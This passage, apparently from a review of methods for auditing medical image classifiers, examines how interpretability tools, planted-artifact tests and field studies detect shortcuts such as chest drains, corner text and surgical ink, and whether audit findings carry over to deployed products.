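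The researchers then trained a new network on a sample in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, and its accuracy was only 53.3%. The correlation in the original sample was about 0.23. If that sample had equal numbers of men and women, and of drinkers and non-drinkers, guessing from sex alone would be right about 61.5% of the time, and the original network did no better. This is strong evidence that the original network relied on sex, although retraining, as in the Brown test, does not examine that network itself. Testing it on men and women separately would have been more direct.

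ICON found no substantial shortcut in another network, which estimated people's age from brain scans with an average error of 2.9 years. Age explained about 77% of the output, and 22% was unexplained. A probe ranked employment status highest after age, presumably because retired people tend to be older.

Rane and colleagues checked eight features that ICON or the probe had ranked highly. For six of these, they could select a group of people in which the feature was uncorrelated with age. The network's error in these groups never differed significantly from its error in matched groups with the usual correlation. A more sensitive statistical test found small dependencies on three features, the ones ICON had ranked highest after age. Blood pressure narrowly missed the threshold (p = 0.0065 against a limit of 0.0063), so the division between features the network relies on and features it only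 encodes is less clear than this result suggests.

ICON's conclusions about sex and age come from the output layer, where the "activations" are the network's score. Anyone could therefore do the calculation using only outputs and recorded features, without access to the network's internals. In simulations where the researchers controlled what each image showed, ICON was clearly the most accurate method in the hidden layers. On a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1, its errors in two such layers were 0.34 and 0.22, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best alternative. At the output, an ordinary regression method did slightly better than ICON (0.14 compared with 0.15). ICON's main contribution is therefore to trace where a feature fades or persists inside the network. A careful analysis of the outputs may work as well as ICON for determining whether the output depends on that feature. Rane and colleagues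 recommend confirming ICON's findings with targeted tests.

### Visual Concept Ranking

A probe measures whether a feature is present in a layer, but an auditor can also calculate how the output would respond if the feature became stronger. Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, do this for models that take images and text and answer in words. CLIP first scores each image for its similarity to as many as 20,000 English words. The software then fits a concept direction v in the model's activations for each word and calculates the directional derivative:

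sensitivity = average over images of (∇ₐS · v)

S is the log-probability of an answer such as "malignant", and ∇ₐS lists how much S changes when each activation changes slightly. The software repeats the calculation on resampled sets of images and keeps only words whose sensitivity reliably differs from zero.

In the network with output = d, the derivative along s is zero, so with an accurate direction this method would correctly show that the network ignores the stamp. It would also work better than single ablations on the network with two copies, because a direction that includes both copies changes them together. But if stamps and disease are correlated in the auditing dataset, the fitted direction may include some of d, which would make the derivative nonzero even though the network ignores the stamp.

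Visual Concept Ranking was tested on simple drawings with paired features, such as squares and circles. The models were trained on drawings in which one feature always went with the label "positive" and another mostly went with "negative". The auditing images reversed the second correlation, so the second feature tended to appear with positive labels. In 60 tests, Visual Concept Ranking gave the second feature the correct negative sign 92% of the time. A simpler method, which correlated CLIP's scores with the model's outputs, did so 18% of the time. It failed because the second feature now appeared mostly in images that the model labelled positive for another reason.

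This is a fair warning against auditing by correlation, but it doesn't show that internal evidence is better than behavioural evidence in general. Janizek and colleagues judged both methods against a behavioural test. They established the correct sign by comparing the model's outputs on images with and without each feature, using a test set in which every combination was equally common. The 92% concerns features the model had learned to use, so it doesn't show that the method avoids flagging features the model ignores. In an earlier round of tests, the planned words for two of the eight feature pairs did not score significantly, and the researchers chose others, such as "loops" for hollow shapes, after seeing the results.

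The method failed on the two pairs that involved position (left or right, and top or bottom), and the researchers excluded these from the 60 tests. They recommend heatmaps for such features.

Janizek and colleagues asked an open model, OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct, whether skin lesions were malignant, and found that "tattoo" and "purpura" (bleeding under the skin) were among the words that raised the score. The images with the highest values for these words mostly showed blue or purple surgical ink. The rankings suggested that ink mattered for darker skin regardless of the prompt, but for lighter skin only if the prompt contained no worked examples.

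To check this, the researchers added four purple dots to pictures of skin, and the model's answers changed as predicted. The ranking had suggested a specific interaction between ink, skin tone and prompt that few auditors would have thought to test. But the pictures came from an image generator and contained no lesions, so the experiment doesn't show how much ink changes the answer for a real mole. The researchers also didn't test dots of another colour, so the model may have responded to dots of any colour.

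The paper also reports that a related model gave lower malignancy scores to pictures of faces, necks and scalps than to plain skin. Its discussion section describes identical lesions on different backgrounds, but its methods section describes generated skin without lesions. The comparison is good evidence that the model's output depends on what the rest of the picture shows, but weaker evidence that the model would miss a melanoma on the scalp.

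### The attention head and the corner text

The boldest claim for internal inspection comes from Muhumuza and Kalenzi in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*: "Mechanistic auditing finds what behavioural testing cannot." They studied a vision transformer with 144 attention heads. Each head computes a weighted average of information from the image's 196 patches:

head output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a₁₉₆v₁₉₆

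The attention weights a add up to about 1, minus any weight the head puts on the token that collects information for the final answer. Each v is a vector that the head computes from one patch. A patch with a high attention weight can still contribute little if its v is close to zero.

On an X-ray with text in the top left corner, one head put 34.6% of its attention on a single corner patch, compared with about 0.5% if spread evenly. In 123 of 200 X-rays (62%), the average corner patch got more than twice as much attention as the average patch in the centre, where the lungs are. Muhumuza and Kalenzi found the same pattern in 79% of 200 NIH images, and similar heads in two other transformers. The 34.6% is an extreme case, since the nine corner patches together received about 15% of the head's attention on average across the 123 X-rays.

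The researchers tested whether the text caused this by using software to fill in the corner with matching texture. Attention to the corner fell in 158 of the 200 images. In the 123 affected images, attention to the lungs rose by a factor of 1.52 on average, while in the others it stayed about the same. So the contents of the corner influence where this head attends. Some of the rise is automatic, because the total amount of attention is fixed and any that leaves the corner must go elsewhere. The researchers had also selected the 123 images for their low attention to the lungs relative to the corner, so some rise might have followed any edit, and they did not fill in a different region as a control.

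The network had learned from everyday photographs and had never diagnosed anything, so the text could not be a shortcut feature for it. After Muhumuza and Kalenzi trained it further on 200 X-rays, 98.4% of the affected images were still affected. They suggest that this training rewarded using the text. But the head may have changed little during such a short training run, and they did not train a comparison network on images without text.

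### Redundancy or non-use

To find out whether the head mattered for diagnosis, Muhumuza and Kalenzi switched off the corresponding head in two X-ray classifiers of the same type. In one, 10 of the 200 diagnoses changed. The rate was 4.9% for the images with high corner attention and 5.2% for the others. In the other classifier, only one diagnosis changed. When they switched off three heads in the first classifier, about 10% of the diagnoses changed, again with no significant difference between the two groups of images.

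They conclude that the classifier must hold the information about the text in many other places. The example with two copies shows that this is possible, but the results would be the same if the classifier did not use the text.

| Test | Expected if other components carry the text | Expected if the classifier ignores the text | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off one head | No specific effect | No specific effect | No specific effect |
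| Switch off every head that carries the text | Diagnoses change mainly in images with text | No specific effect | Not tested |
| Erase the text and repeat the diagnosis | Some diagnoses change | No change | Not tested |

Switching off three heads did not properly test redundancy. Muhumuza and Kalenzi chose the two additional heads because those heads concentrated their attention on few patches, but did not show that either attended to text. Neither head put more than about 9% of its attention on one patch. Damaging any three heads might produce the same rise in changed diagnoses, from 5% to 10%, and the researchers did not switch off randomly chosen heads for comparison. The single-head experiment could also have missed a moderate difference between its two groups, since only six diagnoses changed in one and four in the other.

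The researchers already had 200 X-rays with the corner text filled in, and could easily have run the decisive test of whether the classifiers' diagnoses changed on those images. They report only the change in attention. Because their paper contains no behavioural test for this shortcut, it doesn't show that behavioural testing misses it. The ablation, which is an internal intervention, found nothing.

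### Attention to uninformative patches

Heads that attend to corners may also have a harmless explanation. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* that large transformers reuse some patches from uniform background areas as storage space. These patches, about 2% of the total in one model, had activations roughly ten times as large as the rest. They had lost much of their local information, and a linear probe could identify their position in the image only 22.8% of the time, compared with 41.7% for ordinary patches. But they contained far more information about the whole image. A classifier using a single storage patch identified aircraft types correctly 79.1% of the time, compared with 17.1% for an ordinary patch.

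A head that attends to such a patch may therefore be collecting information about the whole image. When Darcet and colleagues trained models with a few extra tokens, called registers, the unusual patches disappeared and the models performed about as well as before or slightly better.

Later work suggests that this could apply to Muhumuza and Kalenzi's medium-sized network. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) found the unusual patches in smaller models too, along with patches that received very high attention without unusually large activations. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) notes that such patches tend to lie at the edges of images. The pattern is strong enough that *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (2026) has a separate category for background patches that get more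 attention than any part of the object.

The explanation doesn't fit perfectly. Darcet and colleagues' patches closely resemble their neighbours, while text has high contrast, and filling in the text reduced attention to the corner. But when Muhumuza and Kalenzi covered the text with flat grey instead, attention to the corner increased. They attribute this to the contrast between the grey area and its surroundings, but a flat grey area is also the kind of region transformers use for storage. Repeating the study on a transformer with registers would help decide between these explanations. Until then, the similar heads in all three transformers could reflect a general property of these networks as easily as a shortcut.

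### Text-reading heads that affect the answer

Other researchers have found attention heads that carry information about text and do affect the output. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) studied CLIP models, which can misidentify an object in a picture if someone writes the wrong name on it. They ranked the heads by the share of their attention that went to text, then switched them off one after another, starting with the highest share. They kept a head off only if this improved accuracy on images with misleading text, and stopped before accuracy on ordinary images fell by more than one percentage point.

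In one model, switching off these heads raised accuracy on real photographs with misleading text from 54.4% to 71.0%, while accuracy on a set of ordinary photographs fell by only 0.2 points. The researchers never had to switch off more than about 10% of a model's heads. When they left the heads on and increased or decreased the heads' attention to the image, the misleading text became more or less effective accordingly. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) also reports that switching off or reweighting text-reading components significantly improves accuracy on such images.

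Hufe and colleagues repeated the experiment on a melanoma classifier built on CLIP. Misleading text lowered its accuracy by up to 22%, and switching off the text-reading heads recovered up to 19.3%. The text was a deliberate attack that named a wrong diagnosis, so this is not evidence that the classifier had learned to use hospital stamps. But it shows that text-reading heads can have a large and easily measured effect on a diagnosis. To choose these heads, the researchers started with those that attended strongly to text, then used the effect on the output to decide which ones to keep off.

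Muhumuza and Kalenzi are right that ordinary accuracy tests can miss a shortcut, but editing the stamp avoids that problem. Internal inspection would add the most if a classifier used the stamp only in certain cases, such as when the lungs were hard to read. Editing the stamp in a random sample of X-rays might then change very few diagnoses, and the activations could help the auditor choose which images to edit.

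## Searching for shortcuts that nobody has named

Editing a stamp out of an X-ray tests whether a classifier relies on the stamp, but someone has to suspect the stamp first. Discovering an unsuspected shortcut is harder than confirming a suspected one, and most published successes are confirmations. Language models can now do part of the searching, though researchers have mostly tested them on already known shortcuts.

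### Why most successes are confirmations

Researchers measure how well a search works by testing it on known shortcuts, which others have reported or which they have planted themselves. In *LADDER* (2024), a language model looks for groups of images that the classifier gets wrong unusually often, without labels for the artifacts. One test is whether the search finds the link between chest tubes and pneumothorax that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues reported in 2019. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) describes an automatic search inside a vision transformer. Its two examples, graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds, match those in an earlier paper.

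Testing a method on known shortcuts is sensible, because a method that misses them is unlikely to find unknown ones. But passing is only moderate evidence that it can find unknown ones, since researchers who know the answer can adjust a prompt or a word list until the method produces it.

Researchers have sometimes found shortcuts they were not looking for. Lapuschkin and colleagues found the horse tag and the blue padding around the aeroplanes by grouping heatmaps, and Posada-Moreno and colleagues found the letters on the castings by grouping activations. In each case the artifact was visible and common in the images they examined, and a person recognised it. However, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) note in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* that interpretability tools have revealed previously unknown faults in comparatively few cases.

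### Planted tags, stripes and blur

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations of a network help someone who doesn't know what to look for. They trained networks to estimate age groups from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognise ten dog breeds. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background in the training images of one class.

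To test which networks had learned the shortcut, the researchers took images that a network had assigned to other classes, added the artifact, and counted how many the network reassigned to the class with the planted artifact. They called a network "spurious" if it reassigned more than 85% of the images, and "normal" if it reassigned fewer than 10% for every artifact and class.

They then compared the two groups of networks using three kinds of explanation. The first was heatmaps from four gradient-based methods. The second was concept directions, which they used to measure how sensitive a class score was to a concept chosen by the user. The third was a ranking of training images by influence. An image's influence is an estimate of how much the loss on a test image would change if the network were retrained without that training image. If the most influential images for an X-ray all have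 a tag, the network may be using the tag.

They measured the visual similarity of heatmaps on a scale where 1 means identical, and treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The table gives the range across the four methods for the hand X-rays.

| Heatmaps compared | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut network on images with the artifact, and the artifact's true location | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
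| Shortcut network and clean network, both on images without the artifact | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| Shortcut network and clean network, both on images with the artifact | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

The first row is the easy case, where the auditor knows the artifact and has images that contain it. Heatmaps located the tag fairly well but not the blur.

The second row simulates an auditor who has only images without the artifact. A high value means that the shortcut network's heatmaps look normal, so nothing would alert the auditor. One method scored 0.75 for the tag, but the other three scored between 0.35 and 0.39, so their maps did differ from the clean network's. An auditor would struggle to use this difference, because a clean network is rarely available for comparison and an unusual map of an untagged hand does not suggest a tag. Two clean networks might also differ this much, but the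 comparison does not include a second clean network to check.

The third row concerns false alarms. The clean networks' heatmaps looked moderately similar to those of the shortcut networks, even though the clean networks did not use the artifact. For the dog photographs, plain gradient maps matched the tag's location slightly better in clean networks (0.76) than in networks that relied on the tag (0.71). Clark and colleagues' later watermark experiment also suggests that heatmaps can produce false alarms.

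Concept directions raised fewer false alarms. When the researchers tested for each shortcut by name, concept directions revealed the tag and the stripes but not the blur. When the researchers tested only legitimate concepts, such as the finger joints and the wrist, the scores of shortcut and clean networks did not differ significantly. An auditor could therefore confirm that a network responds to the right bones without detecting that it also responds to a tag.

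The influence ranking helped only if the auditor chose a test image with the artifact and then noticed the same artifact in the top training images. A common quality measure for such rankings is the share of top images from the same class as the test image. This share was higher for shortcut networks, so the measure could make a defective network look more trustworthy.

### What 200 people noticed

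Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts but not the other. The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation provided | Clean network, no warning | Shortcut network, no warning | Shortcut network, warning |
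|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept directions | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who received both a warning and concept scores tended to reject the shortcut network. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods worked without a warning. The ratings are slightly more favourable, because even without a warning, people who saw heatmaps or concept scores rated the shortcut network one point below the clean one. The explanations seem to have made them less confident in the network, but not enough to reject it.

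The heatmap measurements in the second row of the earlier table apply to an auditor who doesn't know about the tag and has no image that contains one. Someone auditing the horse classifier would have had many tagged pictures and could have noticed the tag without a warning. The negative result is therefore most convincing for artifacts that are rare in the auditing dataset or that people cannot see, such as blur.

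Automatic grouping of image regions did not solve the problem. One method cuts images into segments and treats groups of similar segments as concepts. In tests, its first step isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) object to these measures in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. Similarity between heatmaps and similarity between lists of training images have different units, so the scores cannot show which kind of explanation is better. The scores can also be hard to interpret. In a test with made-up explanations, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.996 on the measure in the second row of the table, and ideal heatmaps scored 0.991.

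Their alternative replaces the human auditor with a second classifier. For each planted artifact, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They computed explanations for 70 networks of each kind and trained the second classifier to tell which kind of network an explanation came from. The Explainer Divergence Score is the second classifier's accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60 networks, where guessing would give 50%. On the made-up heatmaps, the score was 51% for noise and 82% for the ideal version.

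The researchers then tested real explanations of networks that classified simple computer-generated shapes from the dSprites and 3dshapes datasets. The artifacts were a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe and noise over the whole image.

| Collection and artifact | Heatmaps | Influential training images | Extracted concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 80% | 89% | 72% |
| dSprites, stripe | 83% | 88% | 71% |
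| dSprites, noise | 72% | 80% | 74% |
| 3dshapes, square | 100% | 68% | 60% |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 100% | 87% | 72% |
| 3dshapes, noise | 99% | 70% | 57% |

Every method did better than guessing, even for noise. For 3dshapes, the second classifier was at least 98% accurate on heatmaps of images that had no artifact and came from a class unrelated to the shortcut. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing obvious in those heatmaps that would have let a person make the same classification.

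The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Adebayo and colleagues measured how similar explanations look and whether people act on them, while Cardozo and colleagues measured whether the explanations contain any usable difference. Both can be right if the explanations differ in ways people can't see.

The second classifier also had help that an auditor would lack, because it learned from 70 networks with exactly the shortcut it later had to detect. The shortcut was unknown only in the sense that nobody had described it in words. The main experiments don't test whether a classifier trained on the square would recognise a network that relies on the stripe. Such a test would be closer to discovery, and a positive result on real medical images would be much more useful than the current results.

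### Secret triggers

A competition offered a stricter test because the contestants did not know the answers. The organisers altered a network that classifies ordinary photographs by changing some training labels. For example, they labelled some photographs containing a fork as "cicada", so the network learned to associate forks with cicadas. They disclosed 12 such triggers and kept four others secret.

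*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that two of the five entries identified all four secret triggers: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Two others found three. The triggers produced the planted answer in only 18% to 40% of cases, so the associations were not especially strong. One of the methods that found all four generated image patches that caused the wrong answer. The other used CLIP to turn words into concept directions and ranked the words by how strongly they affected each class.

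This is good evidence that a search can find visible objects that nobody has named. But the contestants knew there were four everyday objects to find, and both successful methods could compare the altered network with a clean one. Some of the disclosed triggers were styles, such as giving the whole picture a jelly-bean texture, and these remained hard to identify, much as Adebayo and colleagues had difficulty with blur.

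Other automated searches also depend on what a person or a model can describe. *SPELUNKA* (2026) presents a fully automatic search for unexpected associations in models that process images and text. The search uses image captions and a language model to propose candidates, so it is more likely to find an object than a faint pattern of scanner noise. Google Research's *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* describes a method that generates images to show which visual changes affect a classifier's output. These images can suggest features that nobody has listed, but a person still has to work out what changed.

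### A language model that scores features

In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (November 2026), researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire reported an experiment in which a language model looked for shortcuts in chest X-rays. They built a strong shortcut into the training data. Of the 1,152 training X-rays, each from a different patient, half showed a pneumothorax and a chest drain and half showed neither, so the drain predicted the label perfectly.

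The classifier was a linear model on top of RAD-DINO, an X-ray foundation model that the researchers left unchanged. They trained a sparse autoencoder on RAD-DINO's activations, which gave 12,288 features, and kept the 120 whose highest activation in an image best separated the training X-rays with a pneumothorax from those without.

For each of the 120 features, the language model, Claude Opus 5.5, received the five training X-rays that activated it most, with the active regions highlighted. The model returned a short description and a score from 0 to 10. It received no drain labels or information about how the feature related to pneumothorax.

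The researchers used two prompts. In the first, they disclosed that every pneumothorax case in the training data had a drain and asked how clearly the feature marked a tube, drain, catheter or line. With this prompt, 24 features passed their threshold. In the second, they did not mention drains and asked whether the feature was a "spurious" cue, meaning one that might be correlated with pneumothorax but was not itself evidence of it. With this prompt, 38 features passed, including features for drains, heart monitor leads, burned-in text and image borders. Of these 38, 18 had also passed with the first prompt.

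The researchers next turned the flagged features into directions that the classifier should ignore. They ranked 600 more X-rays by how strongly each activated the flagged features. Within each diagnosis, they compared the top 40% with the bottom 40%. The difference between the two averages gave one direction, and further directions captured how the pairs of images varied. They then retrained the classifier with a penalty for responding to these directions, similar to the one Pahde and colleagues used.

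Ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 33.3%. Training the same classifier on data in which drains and pneumothorax were unrelated gave 56.0%. Several versions of the penalty matched or exceeded 56.0% when they used the directions from the language model's scores, and the two prompts worked about equally well.

There is also more direct evidence that the search found the drains. The researchers calculated a drain direction from human-checkable labels in an existing public dataset and measured how much of it lay within the span of the eight directions derived from the flagged features. The result was 0.98 out of 1 for both prompts, whereas eight random directions in a 768-dimensional space would capture only about 0.10.

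### How close this comes to discovery

The accuracy figures are much less certain than the result for the drain direction. The test set had 25 patients in each of the four groups, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by 4 percentage points. If a classifier is right for 14 of the 25 patients in a group (56%), its true accuracy for that group could plausibly be between 37% and 73%. Testing the classifiers on the same patients makes comparisons between them somewhat more reliable, but a small lead over balanced training is still weak evidence of a real improvement. The balanced classifier is also a weak baseline, because it was wrong for 44% of the patients in its worst group.

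The experiment used drain labels in other ways too. The researchers calculated the directions from 600 X-rays, with equal numbers of patients with and without drains for each diagnosis. They also chose the number of directions and other settings by worst-group accuracy on 100 labelled patients. A hospital with an undiscovered shortcut could do neither, because it wouldn't know which groups to balance or compare.

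The second prompt is closer to discovery than the first, but it still lists medical devices, image borders, burned-in text, markers, and signs of how the image was taken or the patient positioned. All four kinds of feature that the language model flagged fall into these categories. The search is still useful, since an auditor might not think of heart-monitor leads, and a general list takes little effort to write. But it doesn't show that the language model would flag an artifact of a kind the prompt omits, or one that isn't visible in five highlighted X-rays. Planting a faint blur and running the same search would test this.

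The perfect confounding also made the first selection easier, because a feature for drains was almost certain to be among the 120 that best separated the two diagnoses. In an archive where a shortcut is only weakly correlated with the disease, many legitimate signs might rank above it, and the language model would then never receive its images.

The features flagged for image borders and heart-monitor leads show that RAD-DINO encodes both, but not that the original classifier relied on them. The test groups differed only in diagnosis and drain status, so the improvement is evidence about drains.

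### Reporting what a search could have missed

Auditors cannot count the shortcuts they missed, but they can report how much they searched. For the Goodfire experiment, they would report that the language model examined 120 of 12,288 features, under 1%, and how the researchers chose them. For other methods, they could report the share of variance that ICON leaves unexplained, or the vocabulary of up to 20,000 words that Visual Concept Ranking screens. These figures don't measure the risk from missed shortcuts, because the unexamined features might all be harmless or a single one might affect every diagnosis.

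The auditing dataset also limits what a search can find. Casper, Li and colleagues point out that a method based on a dataset cannot reveal a classifier's response to something the dataset doesn't contain. For any artifact that a person would recognise, an auditor can estimate its likely maximum frequency by checking a random sample of images. If none of 300 randomly chosen images contains a ruler, rulers probably appear in less than about 1% of the images from that source, but this estimate doesn't apply to images from another clinic.

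The most informative measure of a search would be its detection rate for planted artifacts. An auditor could train several test networks with different shortcuts, such as a device, a small mark and blur across the whole image, and have someone who doesn't know what was planted run the search. If the search found eight of ten devices but no blur, the auditor should report both results. The auditor should also report how strongly each artifact was correlated with the label, because a search that finds perfectly correlated artifacts may miss moderately correlated ones.

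The rate at which a method finds known shortcuts should come with a count of its false alarms. *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty Aware* (2023) reports that one method recovered the known spurious feature for 36 of 40 classes of photographs, but the experiment did not measure how many of the method's other suggestions were wrong. The 2,020 candidate words also came from the notes of people who had annotated the same image collection, so the list probably contained most of the answers.

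A high detection rate for planted artifacts applies only to similar artifacts, and classifiers can use shortcuts that few auditors would think to plant. Healthcare in Europe describes a 2024 study by Hill, Koback and Schilling in which networks could predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. A knee contains no plausible sign of either habit, so the networks presumably used other differences between the patients or their images. Attempts to remove these biases had little success because the networks learned other hidden patterns instead. A classifier retrained to ignore every shortcut an audit found may therefore rely on one the audit missed or on a new one, so it needs another audit.

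## Whether an audit's verdict holds for a deployed system

Suppose an audit finds that a pneumothorax classifier does not rely on chest drains. A hospital that buys the classifier would like to conclude that the software in its own radiology department doesn't rely on them either. That conclusion depends on five premises:

1. The network in the audit is the one in the product.
2. The auditing dataset contains the artifacts that occur in the hospital.
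3. The hospital's software prepares images in the same way as the auditor's.
4. Nobody changes the network after the audit.
5. If the audit led to a repair, the repair removed the dependence on the shortcut and did not move it to another feature.

Any of these can fail while the other four hold.

### The network and the product around it

Many published audits examine networks that the researchers trained or rebuilt themselves. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used a copy of CheXNet, and Dreyer and colleagues trained their own melanoma classifier. Such audits show what can go wrong with a certain kind of network and training data, but they are weak evidence about a product whose maker used other images and settings.

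Even an audit of the vendor's own network omits the product's threshold and display. Niehoff, Kalaitzidis and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the clinical performance of an AI-based application*, tested Siemens's AI-Rad Companion on X-rays from 499 consecutive patients at four hospitals. The software gives each finding a confidence score from 1 to 10, and the manufacturer's preset hides findings scored 5 or lower. With this preset, the software found 7 of the 10 pneumothoraces and raised 23 false alarms, but it would have found only 3 with a threshold of 10.

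The threshold also determines whether a shortcut has a visible effect. If a drain raises a healthy patient's score from 2 to 5, the radiologist sees no change, but if it raises the score from 4 to 7, the system reports a false pneumothorax. An audit of the raw scores would detect the network's reliance on the drain in both cases, but the hospital also needs to know how often the drain changes the displayed result at its own threshold.

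### Approved products in clinics

An auditing dataset can lack artifacts that are common in a particular clinic. Field studies of approved products could reveal such gaps, but few compare images with and without an artifact.

Nakamura, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, made that comparison for chest tubes. They tested CXR-AID, a commercial product from Fujifilm, on emergency and intensive-care patients who were X-rayed lying on their backs. They used CT scans to establish who had a pneumothorax and counted each side of the chest separately. The software found 34 of the 50 pneumothoraces with a tube (68%) and 42 of the 64 without one (66%). The results showed no sign of the large gap that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found in their copy of CheXNet.

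This is only mildly reassuring. With so few cases, the true detection rate with a tube could plausibly be anywhere from 15 percentage points lower to 20 points higher than without one. Differences in pneumothorax size may also hide an effect. A working tube removes air and shrinks the pneumothorax, so software that ignored tubes might find fewer of the treated cases. Equal rates could then mean that the tubes had helped the software detect them. A comparison limited to patients with a pneumothorax also can't show whether tubes cause false alarms. CheXNet did worst in Munich when the patients without a pneumothorax had tubes.

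CXR-AID raised false alarms on 19 of the 340 sides without a pneumothorax. Ten involved skin folds and two involved medical devices outside the body. A skin fold can look like the edge of a collapsed lung, so the model could make those ten errors without using a shortcut. But such folds are typical of X-rays of patients lying down, and an auditor who used only images of standing patients might have missed the most common cause of false alarms.

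Miller, Stapelberg and colleagues (2025), in *Market-approved convolutional neural network tasked with classifying skin lesions*, tested Moleanalyzer-pro, the product that Winkler and colleagues had tested with scale bars. Doctors at two Australian clinics photographed 373 suspected melanomas before removing them, and laboratory examination confirmed 114. The software flagged 72 of the melanomas (63%) and cleared 139 of the 259 other lesions (54%). The AUC was 0.602 at one clinic and 0.615 at the other, compared with 0.953 for the images without scale bars in Winkler and colleagues' study.

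A shortcut could cause such a drop. A classifier that had learned to use ink, as the original ink study suggested one might, would lose that clue on unmarked skin. But the choice of lesions could also explain much of the drop. Every lesion in the Australian study had already looked suspicious to an experienced doctor, so the easy benign moles were missing, and almost any classifier would score lower on the rest. Three quarters of the melanomas were also at the earliest stage, before they invade deeper skin. Miller and colleagues compared clinics and stages of melanoma, but not images with and without artifacts, so their result is consistent with a shortcut but does not prove one. A more direct test would be to crop any scale bars and ink out of the stored photographs and run them through the same software again.

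### Preparing the images

The resizing failure of the factory detectors shows that a change in preprocessing alone can undo a good test result. Medical systems also preprocess their images. In *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography*, Muthyala, Yin and colleagues (2026) used two public X-ray collections that store each pixel as one of 256 grey levels. Their own hospital's files allowed up to 65,536 levels, so they had to convert those files first. An audit that uses only public images does not test this conversion.

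Researchers disagree about whether one common step, histogram equalisation, removes shortcuts or creates them. It replaces each pixel's value v with the share of pixels that are no brighter:

new value = (pixels with value ≤ v) ÷ (all pixels)

According to *Debiasing pipeline improves deep learning model generalization* (2022), brightness and contrast made two X-ray collections easy to tell apart until equalisation removed the difference. *Full-resolution Lung Nodule Segmentation from Chest X-ray Images using Residual Encoder-Decoder Networks* (2023) credits equalisation with helping networks work at new sites, but the supporting experiment combined it with isolating the lungs and fading out the ribs, so its own contribution is unclear. Muthyala and colleagues avoided equalisation because of a 2025 study by Dapamede and colleagues, in which networks trained on equalised images did worse elsewhere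 and learned shortcuts.

Both findings could be right. Equalisation makes overall brightness more similar across images, but it can also spread the effect of a local artifact. Suppose equalisation gives a lung pixel a value of 0.5. If a black border filled 20% of the same X-ray, the pixel's value would be 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, so the border would make the lung brighter. An auditor who adds the border after equalisation would miss this effect. Edits for a matched test should therefore be made in the original file, before any preprocessing.

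### Updates

Vendors change their software after approval, and regulators expect them to. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set out one route in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The vendor describes its planned changes in the original application. It can then make these changes without a new application for each one, as the lawyers Brown and Szewczyk explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025). The Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS, 2024) reported that an earlier version of the guidance had a new section on version control for devices already on the market.

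This is reasonable policy, since a vendor may need to correct a fault quickly. But retraining on new images can introduce a shortcut as well as remove one, so an audit's verdict applies only to the version audited. Winkler and colleagues published their experiment in 2021. Miller and colleagues used a newer version of Moleanalyzer-pro, 3.4.1.0, but their Australian study does not establish whether that version still responds to scale bars.

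The images can change even if the software doesn't, for instance when a hospital buys a new scanner. The COVID-19 classifier that Shenouda and colleagues trained lost accuracy on later X-rays from the same institution.

### Repairs

Repairs often weaken a shortcut without removing it, and a retrained network may start to rely on a different one. Better test scores can also hide differences between repaired networks. Müller and Berens compared several repair methods on handwritten digits, chest X-rays and eye scans. Most of the methods split a network's activations into two parts, z₁ for the disease and z₂ for the confounder, and add a penalty during training:

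total loss = classification loss + λ · dependence between z₁ and z₂

The penalty is meant to keep information about the confounder, such as the patient's sex, out of the part that predicts the disease. A higher λ gives the penalty more weight. The best results came from using this kind of training on rebalanced data, in which the rarer combinations of disease and confounder appear more often.

Müller and Berens also examined the activations and found differences between methods that the classification scores did not capture. Even if a repaired network does not use leftover information about the confounder, a later update could cause it to do so again, for example if the vendor retrained only the final layer on data in which sex and disease were correlated. This is a good reason to inspect a repaired network internally even if it passes a behavioural test.

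### Flaws that many classifiers share

A vendor that builds on a foundation model starts with whatever that model encodes, and further training may not remove it. For example, the attention to image corners remained after training on X-rays.

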